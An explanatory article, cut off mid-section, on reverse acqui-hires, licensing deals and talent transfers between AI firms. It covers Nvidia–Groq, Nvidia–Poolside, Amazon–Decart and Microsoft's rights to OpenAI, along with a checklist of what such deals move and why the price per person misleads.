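# Acqui-hires, licensing deals and talent transfers between AI firms

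## What these deals are and why firms use them

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. The word dates from 2005, and the practice became familiar in the 2010s, when large software firms bought small ones, kept the engineers and often shut down the product. Since March 2024 the largest American technology firms have used a variant, the reverse acqui-hire, to obtain AI start-ups' people and methods. The larger firm hires a start-up's key staff and pays for a licence to its technology, while the start-up stays legally independent. Payments range from a few hundred million dollars to the $20 billion that the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay in its December 2025 deal with Groq, a smaller chip designer.

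These deals don't require any company to change owner, so they may not appear in a list of mergers. Yet within days, much of what a firm needs to build an advanced AI system can move from one firm to another.

### Between hiring and buying

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, set the pattern. According to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection, announced that he was moving to Microsoft, and within hours it was clear that nearly all of the start-up's seventy employees were going too. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection appointed new leaders and began selling its technology to businesses.

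Buying a company's shares, by contrast, gives the buyer control of the whole legal entity, including its contracts, debts and disputes. The buyer pays shareholders in proportion to their holdings, whether they are founders, engineers or investors, as Hutchinson explains in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (2026). Nvidia bought Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, for $13 billion in September 2026, according to 卜's *黄仁勋要“亲自下场”？*. A smaller example is Meta's purchase of the coding start-up Conductor, which Dina (2026) reported in November in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*. An ordinary acqui-hire is legally the same kind of transaction. Only the buyer's motive differs, and Fridman points out that US merger-filing rules take no account of motive.

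Ordinary recruitment involves no deal between firms. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the start-up took on the six in September 2026, including veterans of Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep. Ineffable Intelligence gained whatever those people knew, but a firm that recruits this way normally pays the old employer nothing and gets no right to its software.

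A reverse acqui-hire also gives the hiring firm the right to use the start-up's technology, usually under a non-exclusive licence, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. Hutchinson doubts that this freedom is worth much once the founding engineers have left. The boundaries of the category are loose. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI as part of its deal, and in November 2026 Amazon agreed to acquire technology from Decart outright and hire the people behind it. The names also vary. Hutchinson writes "pracquisition" (for "practically an acquisition"), while others use "HALO" (for "hire and license out") or "pseudo-acquisition". It helps to try all of these names when searching for coverage of a deal.

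### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes computing power, data, experienced staff, a lot of money, and a training pipeline, which is the software and procedures that turn data and computing power into a trained model. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn for its model factory* (2026) quotes a letter in which Poolside, a start-up that built coding models, explained its deal with Nvidia to investors and gave unusually specific figures.

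Poolside ran out of computing power. At the end of 2025, its management wrote, the company had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Management believed that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough for a model to rival the frontier, but that the following year's frontier would need a cluster more than ten times larger. Data-centre space and contracted computing power were scarce, as well as capital. Management was explaining to investors why the company had left the race and had reasons to say it came close, so its claim about rivalling the frontier deserves more scepticism than the $2 billion figure for the cluster.

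Eiso Kant, Poolside's chief executive, said that fewer than 70 people built the company's model and that fewer than 115 worked in engineering and research altogether. Nvidia offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and licensed Poolside's training pipeline, called the "Model Factory". If most of the offers went to technical staff, Nvidia was trying to hire nearly everyone who knew how to run the pipeline.

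These deals move staff and pipeline most readily. A licence can also cover model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The receiving firm can use the weights to run the existing model, but it cannot learn from them alone how to build the next one. Data is harder to transfer because some of what a start-up holds may belong to its customers. Scale AI prepares training data for other developers. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes how Google and OpenAI ended their contracts with Scale AI after its deal with Meta because they worried that their proprietary information would reach a competitor.

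Computing power mostly stays where it is. Poolside's infrastructure company, spun out in January 2026, went on building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas. The receiving firm seldom needs the start-up's chips and more often supplies chips that the start-up's people need. In *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, Dina (2026) quotes Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, as saying, "Joining Amazon gives our team the scale." A transfer should therefore add most to a firm that already has chips, data centres and cash but lacks a team or a working method.

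### Why not buy the company?

The first reason Hutchinson gives for these deals is speed, since the parties don't have to negotiate a merger agreement or wait between signing and closing. Large acquisitions fall under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), the US law that makes firms report them in advance and then wait. Significant US merger investigations now average nearly a year, which is a long time in a field where a firm can lose a training cluster in six weeks. The deal can also be blocked. Hutchinson cites the publisher Penguin Random House, which agreed in 2020 to buy Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion, lost in court nearly two years later, and owed a $200 million break-up fee.

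Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, agrees that the firms reached these deals within weeks but doubts that speed was the main point. Haekens cites a New York Times report in which people involved in the deals described a desire to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Fridman reaches the same view by arguing that the early targets were successful companies, worth the price of a formal acquisition, so the unusual structure needs another explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, cites a Financial Times report that an acqui-hire (here in the reverse form) could let Nvidia take Reflection AI's staff and technology without a lengthy review.

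The companies describe the deals differently. Inflection's chief operating officer insisted that the firm was wholly independent and that Microsoft had no investment in it. Poolside's management told investors that its deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Fridman's argument from success also fits the later deals less well. Poolside had already lost its cluster, and a start-up in that position has its own reasons to accept a licence fee. Structuring a deal this way also does not guarantee that it escapes review. Amazon's deal with Decart was awaiting regulatory clearance when Peddie (2026) described it in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*. Avoiding a filing was probably a strong motive in 2024 and 2025, but it is a poor assumption to make about every new case.

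The deals also provide money for investors. The legal scholars Brian Broughman, Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, whom Fridman quotes, consider the licence fee "really a means to pay off" the start-up's venture capitalists, the funds that financed it early in exchange for shares. Hutchinson explains that if founders simply left, investors could accuse them and the board of breaching their duties to the company. A fee gives the investors something and lets the board present the transaction as a genuine commercial sale of rights. The use of the money fits this account. Inflection passed Microsoft's payment to its investors immediately, and Poolside plans to distribute Nvidia's $6 billion by the end of 2027. After Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI, people working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what the company would do with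 the technology.

At Groq, however, the licence was more than a pretext. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has built a server rack, the Groq 3 LPX, on Groq's technology, and that Groq now plans to deploy those racks. Whether a licence matters technically has to be judged separately for each deal.

Another attraction is that a firm that does not buy a company does not automatically take on its debts, customer contracts, lawsuits, or obligations to employees the firm did not choose. This motive is an inference from how the deals work, and no dealmaker has admitted to it. Courts can also sometimes hold a firm liable for the obligations of a business it has in substance taken over. Microsoft paid $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue, which suggests that receiving firms do not think the deal structure fully protects them.

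### Who gains and who loses

Founders and the engineers who move with them usually do best. They get senior jobs and generous pay, and sometimes shares in a much larger company.

Investors' returns depend on when they bought. Hutchinson quotes figures for Inflection showing that early investors received 1.5 times their $225 million and later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those payouts total almost $1.8 billion, far more than the $650 million Microsoft paid, so the figures must include something else, such as unspent cash, or be wrong; Haekens notes that nobody has published exact numbers. It is still plausible that later investors earn lower returns, because they pay close to the peak price and count on a sale or stock-market listing above it, which becomes unlikely once the team has left. Hutchinson reports that investors in Adept, a developer of AI agents whose founders went to Amazon,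 got back the $414 million they had put in but made no profit. Getting capital back quickly helps somewhat, because a fund can invest it again.

Employees who get no job offer carry the most risk. Fridman writes that their shares often end up worthless. When Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, about 250 colleagues were left without leadership until another start-up, Cognition, bought the company. Haekens cites a report that only four people still worked at Adept by August 2025. The remaining staff at Character.AI fared better. The company paid them cash from part of Google's money and gave them shares in the restructured company, but it stopped developing its own models because it could not afford to train them.

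Two former Groq engineers challenged this way of dividing the proceeds in October 2026, when they sued Groq's directors and a former officer in Delaware. They allege that the board handed Nvidia the company's technology and workforce without holding a shareholder vote or trying to get the best price (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). The plaintiffs say about $17 billion went to Groq as a licence fee and about $3 billion in Nvidia stock went to certain executives and staff (Kwon 2026, *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"*). Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought substantial value to investors and employees.

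Siegel Singh worries about how these deals affect people who were never party to one. Engineers accept the risk of joining a start-up partly for a share in its eventual sale, and some later use that money to found their own companies. If founders can leave and take only a few employees with them, joining looks less attractive. Fridman shares the concern but grants that competition for talent can also raise salaries and give good people the resources to build better products.

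### The deals from March 2024 to November 2026

The entries up to July 2025 come from Fridman. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported the Mechanize deal as a proposal, and the Reflection entry refers only to talks.

- March 2024: Microsoft hires nearly all of Inflection's staff and pays the company $650 million.
- June 2024: Amazon hires Adept's founders and almost two-thirds of its employees, and licenses its technology.
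- August 2024: Google hires Character.AI's founders and thirty employees, and pays the company $2.7 billion.
- August 2024: Amazon hires the founders and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a robotics start-up, and pays $380 million.
- June 2025: Meta pays $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive and some technical staff join Meta.
- July 2025: Google hires key Windsurf staff and pays $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence.
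- September 2025: Nvidia spends over $900 million to hire the leaders of Enfabrica, a chip start-up, and license its technology, by Hutchinson's account.
- December 2025: Nvidia agrees its $20 billion deal with Groq; Kwon puts the number of engineers who moved at 150 to 200.
- August 2026: Google proposes a $1.5 billion deal for the technology and talent of Mechanize, an AI start-up.
- August 2026: Nvidia licenses Poolside's pipeline for $6 billion, offers 109 people jobs and invests $1 billion in the company.
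- October 2026: Nvidia holds early talks with Reflection AI, a developer of openly available models, about a purchase or a larger stake.
- November 2026: Amazon agrees to pay about $7.5 billion for Decart's software for running AI models efficiently, and to hire its three co-founders and researchers.

### What to ask about any transfer

The announced price seldom reveals much about any of these deals. Anyone following one has to find out:

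- What moved? Staff, software, data, weights and legal rights each need a separate answer.
- Whom did the firms tell, and when? Regulators, shareholders, customers and employees may have learned at different times, or not at all.
- How much capability arrived? The same team is worth more to a firm that lacked one than to a firm with several.
- Who can now build a frontier model? The answer may have changed for the start-up as well as for the firm that hired its people.
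- Who is bound by the start-up's legal duties and its public promises about safety, now that the people who made those promises work somewhere else?

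## Listing what a deal transfers and what it leaves behind

Companies announcing one of these deals usually name a licence and a few people. They seldom mention the training data, the rights to later versions or the staff who got no offer, and the press then attaches one large dollar figure to the whole deal. Finding out what a deal transferred means breaking it into parts and looking for evidence on each.

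### The checklist

Eight items cover nearly everything that one AI firm can obtain from another.

- People. Staff bring practical knowledge that nobody wrote down, and Haekens notes that people who already work as a team can be more productive. Count those who start work at the new firm, not the offers, and find out which team they came from and whether the founders are among them.
- Licence. The start-up still owns the technology, and the receiving firm gets permission to use it. The scope settles which software, patents and confidential methods the firm may use, for what purposes, and whether it may sell access to customers. Only an exclusive licence keeps the technology from rivals. A firm without the right to modify can only run the software as delivered, while a firm with that right can build its own successor.
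- Training pipeline. The firm can train new models, including models larger than the start-up could afford. It still needs chips and data, and in practice some people who know the software.
- Model weights. The firm can run the existing model and adapt it with further training. If the start-up has already published the weights, anyone can download them, and a licence to them adds little.
- Data. Training text, users' conversations, human ratings and test questions let a firm repeat the start-up's training or improve models of its own. Customer contracts and privacy law may forbid the start-up from handing some of this over.
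- Computing power. Chips, data-centre leases and reserved cloud capacity let a firm train and run models straight away.
- Equity stake. Part-ownership gives the firm a share of any later profit, and sometimes a board seat or access to the accounts. It does not by itself give any right to use the technology.
- Release from legal claims. The start-up promises not to sue over the hiring, and perhaps over the use of its secrets. New staff can then carry on with the same work at once, whereas a cautious employer without a release would keep them off projects where they might use their old employer's confidential methods. The promise binds only the company that made it, so shareholders, customers and regulators can still bring claims.

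A table of what a deal transfers should include "unclear" as a possible entry. If an announcement doesn't mention training data, the data may or may not have been transferred, and readers can easily mistake a blank cell for a "no".

Each answer also needs a source label. A term counts as confirmed (C) if one of the companies stated it publicly or in a financial filing. Everything else counts as reported (R), including terms from leaked documents, unnamed sources and press accounts that don't give a source. People who leak a price may want it to look high or low.

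### Microsoft and Inflection: a team and permission to keep working

Suleyman announced the move to Microsoft publicly, but the often-repeated total of $650 million is less certain. Fridman relies partly on a Reuters story whose headline attributed the figure to a source.

Haekens writes that just two people stayed at Inflection, while Fridman says only that nearly everyone left. In both accounts, Inflection kept its technology but almost none of the people who had built it.

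Both scholars describe the licence as covering Inflection's AI models, so Microsoft presumably received the weights. ComSoc Tech Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) quotes an unnamed source who said that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would offer the models to customers. If so, the licence allowed more than internal use. It was also non-exclusive in effect, because Inflection went on to sell its technology to businesses. It is unclear whether Microsoft received the training pipeline or the conversations of Inflection's million-plus users.

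Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring, for which Microsoft paid $30 million, probably mattered more than its share of the price suggests. Microsoft was setting up a new consumer AI division and wanted Inflection's people to do much the same work there. A lawsuit could have delayed that for months.

Accounts of Microsoft's equity in Inflection appear to conflict. Fridman lists Microsoft among the investors that had earlier helped Inflection raise more than $1.5 billion, but Inflection's chief operating officer later said Microsoft had no investment in the company. Both statements could be true if the payout to investors also bought out Microsoft's shares, though this is a guess.

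### Nvidia and Groq: $20 billion or $17 billion

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model, so the pipeline and weights items don't apply. Nvidia wanted the design of Groq's "language processing unit" (LPU) and the engineers who could develop it.

Both companies have confirmed the outline of this deal. AFP's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025) reports that Groq said it had granted a non-exclusive licence and that its founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other team members would join Nvidia. In PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq*, an Nvidia spokesperson confirmed the licence and the hiring of engineers, and added, "We haven't acquired Groq." Nvidia also listed the licence among the highlights of its quarterly results.

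Most press reports put the price at $20 billion. *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) cites a lower figure from Nvidia's annual accounts, with $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion, including interest, within a year. Consistent with this, Nvidia (2026) later reported that it owed $3.92 billion under the Groq licence agreement in late January 2026, paid $2.94 billion over the next six months and still owed $986 million on 26 July.

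The missing $3 billion is most likely the Nvidia stock that, according to the former engineers' lawsuit, went to certain Groq executives and staff. If they must stay at Nvidia to receive the shares, accounting rules treat the shares as pay for future work and exclude them from the purchase price. So $17 billion is the better figure for what Nvidia paid Groq, and $20 billion is a plausible estimate of the deal's total cost to Nvidia.

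Nvidia's accounts also give a rare clue to what it thought it was buying. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85%, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any separately identifiable asset. Under US accounting rules, a trained team is part of goodwill because it does not count as a separate asset. Goodwill also includes any extra profit Nvidia expects from combining Groq's designs with its own products, so the $14.4 billion does not measure the value of the engineers alone.

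Those rules also allow a firm to record goodwill only when it has obtained what accountants consider a business. A firm can obtain such a business without buying shares in the company that ran it, so the goodwill is consistent with the spokesperson's denial. A buyer's accounts can therefore show more about the substance of a deal than its press statements do.

Other terms were still unclear three months after signing. In March 2026, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia's chief executive to ask which Groq employees it had hired, what share of the workforce they made up, who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. Press accounts partly answer the questions about staff. Kwon put the number hired at 150 to 200 engineers, while 杨 writes in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权* that Nvidia took the great majority of Groq's employees.

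The senators also overstated the deal by repeating a press description of Nvidia as getting "all of Groq's assets". Peddie reports in *Nvidia makes a dramatic gigantic acquisition licensing deal with Groq* that Groq kept its cloud service, GroqCloud, and appointed Simon Edwards as chief executive. The senators are more convincing when, like Hutchinson, they question what a non-exclusive licence is worth once the engineers have left. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, similarly wrote that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive", as ComSoc Tech Blog reported.

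Nobody has published the clause on modification, but Nvidia almost certainly needed permission to modify Groq's chips to build its Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia bought no shares at signing, but The Next Web reports that it later joined a funding round that valued Groq at $3.5 billion.

### Nvidia and Poolside: a pipeline without the founders

All the main terms of this deal were leaked. They come from Poolside's letter to investors, which the newsletter Newcomer obtained, and from people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Next Web noted that Nvidia had not commented and Poolside had not published the letter. Even so, the figures are probably accurate, because managers who misstate a deal's terms to their own investors risk a lawsuit. The Bloomberg account is weaker confirmation than it seems, because its sources may have read the same letter.

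Reports differ on what Nvidia licensed, which is the most important item here. 杨, relaying Bloomberg, calls the $6 billion a fee for Poolside's models, while The Next Web describes a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory pipeline. The second description makes more sense because Poolside had already released its Laguna model openly, so Nvidia had no need to pay billions for the weights. It also fits Nvidia's aim as PCWPlus' *6 milliárd dollárral építene amerikai riválist a DeepSeeknek az Nvidia* relays it from the Wall Street Journal, which is to use Poolside's technology to build one of the world's strongest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

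The licence almost certainly includes a right to modify the pipeline, although no report mentions one. Nvidia plans to train much larger models than Poolside could, and software that works on a small cluster needs changes before it works on a big one.

The 109 people with job offers worked on Laguna, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. They are therefore the people best able to operate the pipeline, but the number who accepted matters more than the number of offers. Poolside's three founders are staying, so Nvidia would get the company's builders without the people who had set their direction. In the other three deals, the founders led the move.

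Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. That buys about 7.7% of the company ($1 billion out of $13 billion), on top of whatever Nvidia already held. Unlike the licence fee, the investment would normally stay in the company. Poolside also keeps its data-centre business.

According to The Next Web, Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee.

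### Amazon and Decart: software without models

Amazon confirmed in November 2026 that it would hire Decart's three founders and its research team and acquire the technology behind DOS, Decart's software for making AI models run more efficiently. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, adds that Amazon did not disclose the terms and that the $7.5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's sources. The figure is more credible because Anthropic reportedly tried to buy Decart for $6 billion in August, before withdrawing in September.

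DOS works on kernels, small pieces of code that a chip runs across many cores at once. One technique, kernel fusion, combines several kernels into one that needs less hardware. The platform also includes compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. Decart claims that DOS can cut the cost of some models a hundredfold, but that figure is for its best cases, and typical savings are likely to be far smaller.

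For Amazon, the deal is more like obtaining extra chips than obtaining a model. If the software gets more work out of each of Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon can train and serve larger models with the hardware it has. Amazon had probably acquired some of this know-how before the deal, since the two companies' engineers had worked together on Trainium since 2025.

Decart keeps its own models, including Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, which generate virtual environments. This is one of the few deals where the reporting makes clear that the models stay behind. But Amazon is buying the DOS software outright, which would let it stop anyone else from using it, including Decart, which wrote it. Decart used DOS to develop at least one of its own models, so it would need Amazon's permission to keep using it. Whether it has that permission is the most useful thing to find out about the remaining company. The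 deal was still awaiting regulatory clearance in late November, so all of these terms are plans.

### The deals compared

The marks C and R have the meanings given above. "Inferred" means that the companies' later conduct or plans point to the answer.

| Item | Microsoft–Inflection | Nvidia–Groq | Nvidia–Poolside | Amazon–Decart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Suleyman (C); nearly all of some 70 staff (R) | Founder, president and other staff (C); 150–200 engineers (R) | Offers to 109 staff; founders stay (R) | Three founders and the research team (C) |
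| Licence | AI models (R); non-exclusive (inferred) | Chip technology, non-exclusive (C) | Model Factory, non-exclusive (R) | None needed: Amazon buys the software (C) |
| Right to modify | Unclear | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, as owner |
| Training pipeline | Unclear | Does not apply | Yes (R) | No: DOS makes models more efficient |
| Model weights | Yes (R) | Does not apply | Already public | Stay with Decart (R) |
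| Data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Computing power | Unclear | GroqCloud stays with Groq (R) | Data centre stays with Poolside (R) | Unclear |
| Equity stake | None, according to Inflection (C) | None at signing; joined a later round (R) | $1 billion (R) | Unclear |
| Release from claims | $30 million (R) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Payment for technology | $620 million (R) | $17 billion (C) | $6 billion (R) | About $7.5 billion (R) |

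Data is unclear in all four columns. It is the hardest item for outsiders to observe because a copied dataset leaves no public trace, whereas a new employee may list a job change on a public profile and a new product may reveal borrowed technology.

The next table covers six smaller or less documented deals. Its figures come from Fridman, Haekens and SiliconANGLE, who mostly rely on press reports, so they all count as R.

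| Deal | Who moved | Technology or stake | Payment | Who or what stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Adept | Founders, about two-thirds of staff | Licence | $25 million, or at least $330 million | About a third of staff |
| Google–Character.AI | Founders, 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive licence | $2.7 billion | About 100 staff, who now own and run the company |
| Amazon–Covariant | Founders, about a quarter of staff | Non-exclusive licence | $380 million | About three-quarters of staff |
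| Meta–Scale AI | Chief executive, some technical staff | 49% stake | $14 billion | Most staff, 51% of the shares |
| Google–Windsurf | Founders, core technical team | Non-exclusive licence | $2.4 billion | About 250 staff |
| Google–Mechanize (talks only) | Some specialists in building and evaluating models | Non-exclusive licence | About $1.5 billion | Unclear |

Haekens gives $25 million as the licence fee for Adept and cites a New York Times report that Amazon would pay Adept at least $330 million in total. These figures may both be right. The deal is close in size to Covariant's when measured by total payments, but tiny when measured by licence fee alone.

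Scale AI is the exception in the table because Meta bought shares. A 49% stake entitles Meta to nearly half of any future profit, but Meta would need a separate contract for any right to Scale's software or to the data Scale prepares for other customers. Haekens describes the arrangement as closer to a continuing partnership than the other deals are.

Google's proposed deal with Mechanize should be listed in the table only as a proposal. On 5 August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the companies were in talks, citing four people who had spoken to Business Insider. Such talks often fail, as Anthropic's with Decart did. The entry should change only when one of the companies confirms a signed agreement or Mechanize's specialists start working at Google. If the deal closed, it would fall mainly under training pipeline and data in the checklist. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and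 grading systems for training AI agents, and Google reportedly wants them to improve its coding models.

### Why price per person misleads

Commentators often divide the price of a deal by the number of people who moved. Nvidia's $6 billion deal with Poolside comes to about $55 million for each of 109 offers, and Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection comes to about $9 million for each of seventy employees. These figures alone don't show that Nvidia paid each engineer six times as much as Microsoft did, or that each one was six times as valuable.

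Neither conclusion follows. The $55 million is not pay, because the fee goes to Poolside and then to its investors. Engineers who accept Nvidia's offers will earn whatever their employment contracts provide, which can't be inferred from the fee. The two amounts can differ widely, as in the Groq deal. Nvidia's $17 billion, divided among 150 to 200 engineers, is $85 million to $113 million each. The stock that allegedly went to executives and staff would average $15 million to $20 million each if the same number of people had shared it, but the plaintiffs say that only some did.

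The price per person doesn't measure capability either. Part of the price pays for software and, in Inflection's case, a promise not to sue. Another part depends on what will satisfy the start-up's investors, which has more to do with past funding rounds than with the staff's skill. Google's deal with Character.AI works out to about $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved, nine times the figure for Inflection, but some of that money bought out investors and some went to employees who stayed behind.

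The price per person can even rise when a transfer goes badly. If only 60 of the 109 Poolside employees accepted Nvidia's offer and the fee stayed the same, the price per person would rise from $55 million to $100 million, although Nvidia would have obtained fewer of the people who know how to run the pipeline.

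## Recognising transfers made by a licence alone or by hiring alone

A firm can license a rival's technology without hiring any of its staff, or hire the staff without signing anything with the rival. Both are easier to miss than the combined deals above, because a licence alone doesn't cause many job changes at once for reporters to notice, and hiring alone involves no contract between the firms, no price and usually no announcement from the firm losing staff.

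### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies have published an unusual amount about their licence. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is too vague to settle a contract dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

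Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms in October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, lasts through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

The research category excludes model architecture (the design of the network), model weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to all of those. It includes models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use. The companies did not mention the code for pretraining, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Pretraining methods probably count as research, in which case Microsoft would first lose its rights to what is most useful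 for building a new model.

Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, its models are subject to computing thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems that trained the leading models of October 2025. The companies gave no number and did not explain what happens when a model reaches the thresholds. They are most naturally read as ceilings, and ceilings that high would not have stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to build an ordinary frontier model.

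The only safety condition in the announcement is that Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models come "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not define the phrase or name anyone to choose and check the guardrails, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft is meeting the condition.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that Microsoft's exclusive licence and the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published identical summaries of an amended agreement that made the licence non-exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*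 (2026) presents as a concession OpenAI made to end the exclusivity.

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Models built after AGI | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Unclear |
| Confidential research methods | Through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI | Unclear |
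| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Unclear |
| Computing thresholds for Microsoft | Apply before OpenAI declares AGI | Unclear |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

Willison concluded that the April amendment had ended the AGI clause. The evidence is the summary's statement that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". But that applies only to the payments, and Microsoft's rights to models had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025. AGI could still matter for the research methods and the computing thresholds.

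An amendment normally leaves in force any terms it does not change, so Microsoft probably still has a right to OpenAI's methods, and the guardrail condition probably still applies. But a five-point public summary of a long contract is weak evidence for either conclusion, so the entry should be "unclear" until one of the companies publishes more.

Microsoft's accounts are less informative about its licence from OpenAI than Nvidia's were about Groq. The note on OpenAI in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, mentions the October agreement and a stake of about 25%, but not the terms of the licence. The note does show that looking for a large licence fee would be the wrong way to find this transfer, because most of the visible money went to Microsoft, the firm receiving the technology. Microsoft had committed $13 billion of funding to OpenAI, but in that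 one year it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, presumably mostly for cloud computing.

### Apple's use of Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology under a multi-year agreement. They announced no transfer of staff, and said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers Apple designed to handle users' requests privately.

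A device or server needs a model's weights to run it, so Apple must hold the weights of any model that runs on its own hardware. These could be smaller models derived from Gemini, with Google keeping the largest models to itself. The reference to Google's cloud technology also doesn't show how much of the work, such as training, happens in Google's data centres.

A phone has far too little memory for a frontier model, so Apple needs small models that keep as much of Gemini's ability as possible. The usual way to make one is distillation, training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Engineers give the teacher many questions and tasks, record its answers, and train the student to produce similar ones. If they also have the teacher's weights, they can record the probability it assigned to every possible next word, which gives the student more to learn from than the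 final text.

Apple would need permission to distil Google's model, because AI developers' standard terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one. The January statement did not mention distillation, so a press account that Apple has this right should carry the mark R from the previous section. Apple's plans make such a right likely, but Google could instead have supplied small models it had distilled itself, in which case Apple would depend on Google for each new version.

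### Which rights let a firm build its own successor

Customers who use a model through an API send requests to the owner's computers and get answers back. They can build products on the model, but the owner can raise the price, change the model or end their access. They also learn little about how the owner trained it. If the contract allows distillation, they can use the answers to train a model that imitates the original on the tasks they chose, but they may need answers from the owner's next model to keep up.

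A firm that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the owner. It can run and adapt the model, and use it to write and grade training data for other models. This may be enough to improve the model, but a new generation usually needs a fresh training run, often with a different design, more data and much more computing power.

To build its own successor model, a firm needs the methods, including how to filter and mix the training data, how to choose the settings for a large run from the results of small ones, and how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Records of failed experiments are also valuable, since the receiving firm can avoid repeating them. Good researchers can work out much of this themselves, so disclosure mainly saves time and computing power.

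Microsoft's October 2025 terms covered both weights and methods, which makes them much stronger than an ordinary cloud customer's contract. But a right to use something does not prove that anyone has handed it over or that the receiving firm's engineers have used it. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was building its own frontier models by June 2026. OpenAI's methods may have helped, but so may the team Microsoft hired from Inflection, and the existence of the models does not distinguish between these explanations. For Apple, the disclosure of methods should stay "unclear", because Google could let Apple adapt Gemini without explaining how it trained Gemini.

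### Hiring without a licence

Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025 is a prominent example of group hiring, in which a firm hires several people from the same rival within a short time. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff that the press obtained. The memo named eleven recruits, of whom seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants. Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, became the division's chief scientist in July.

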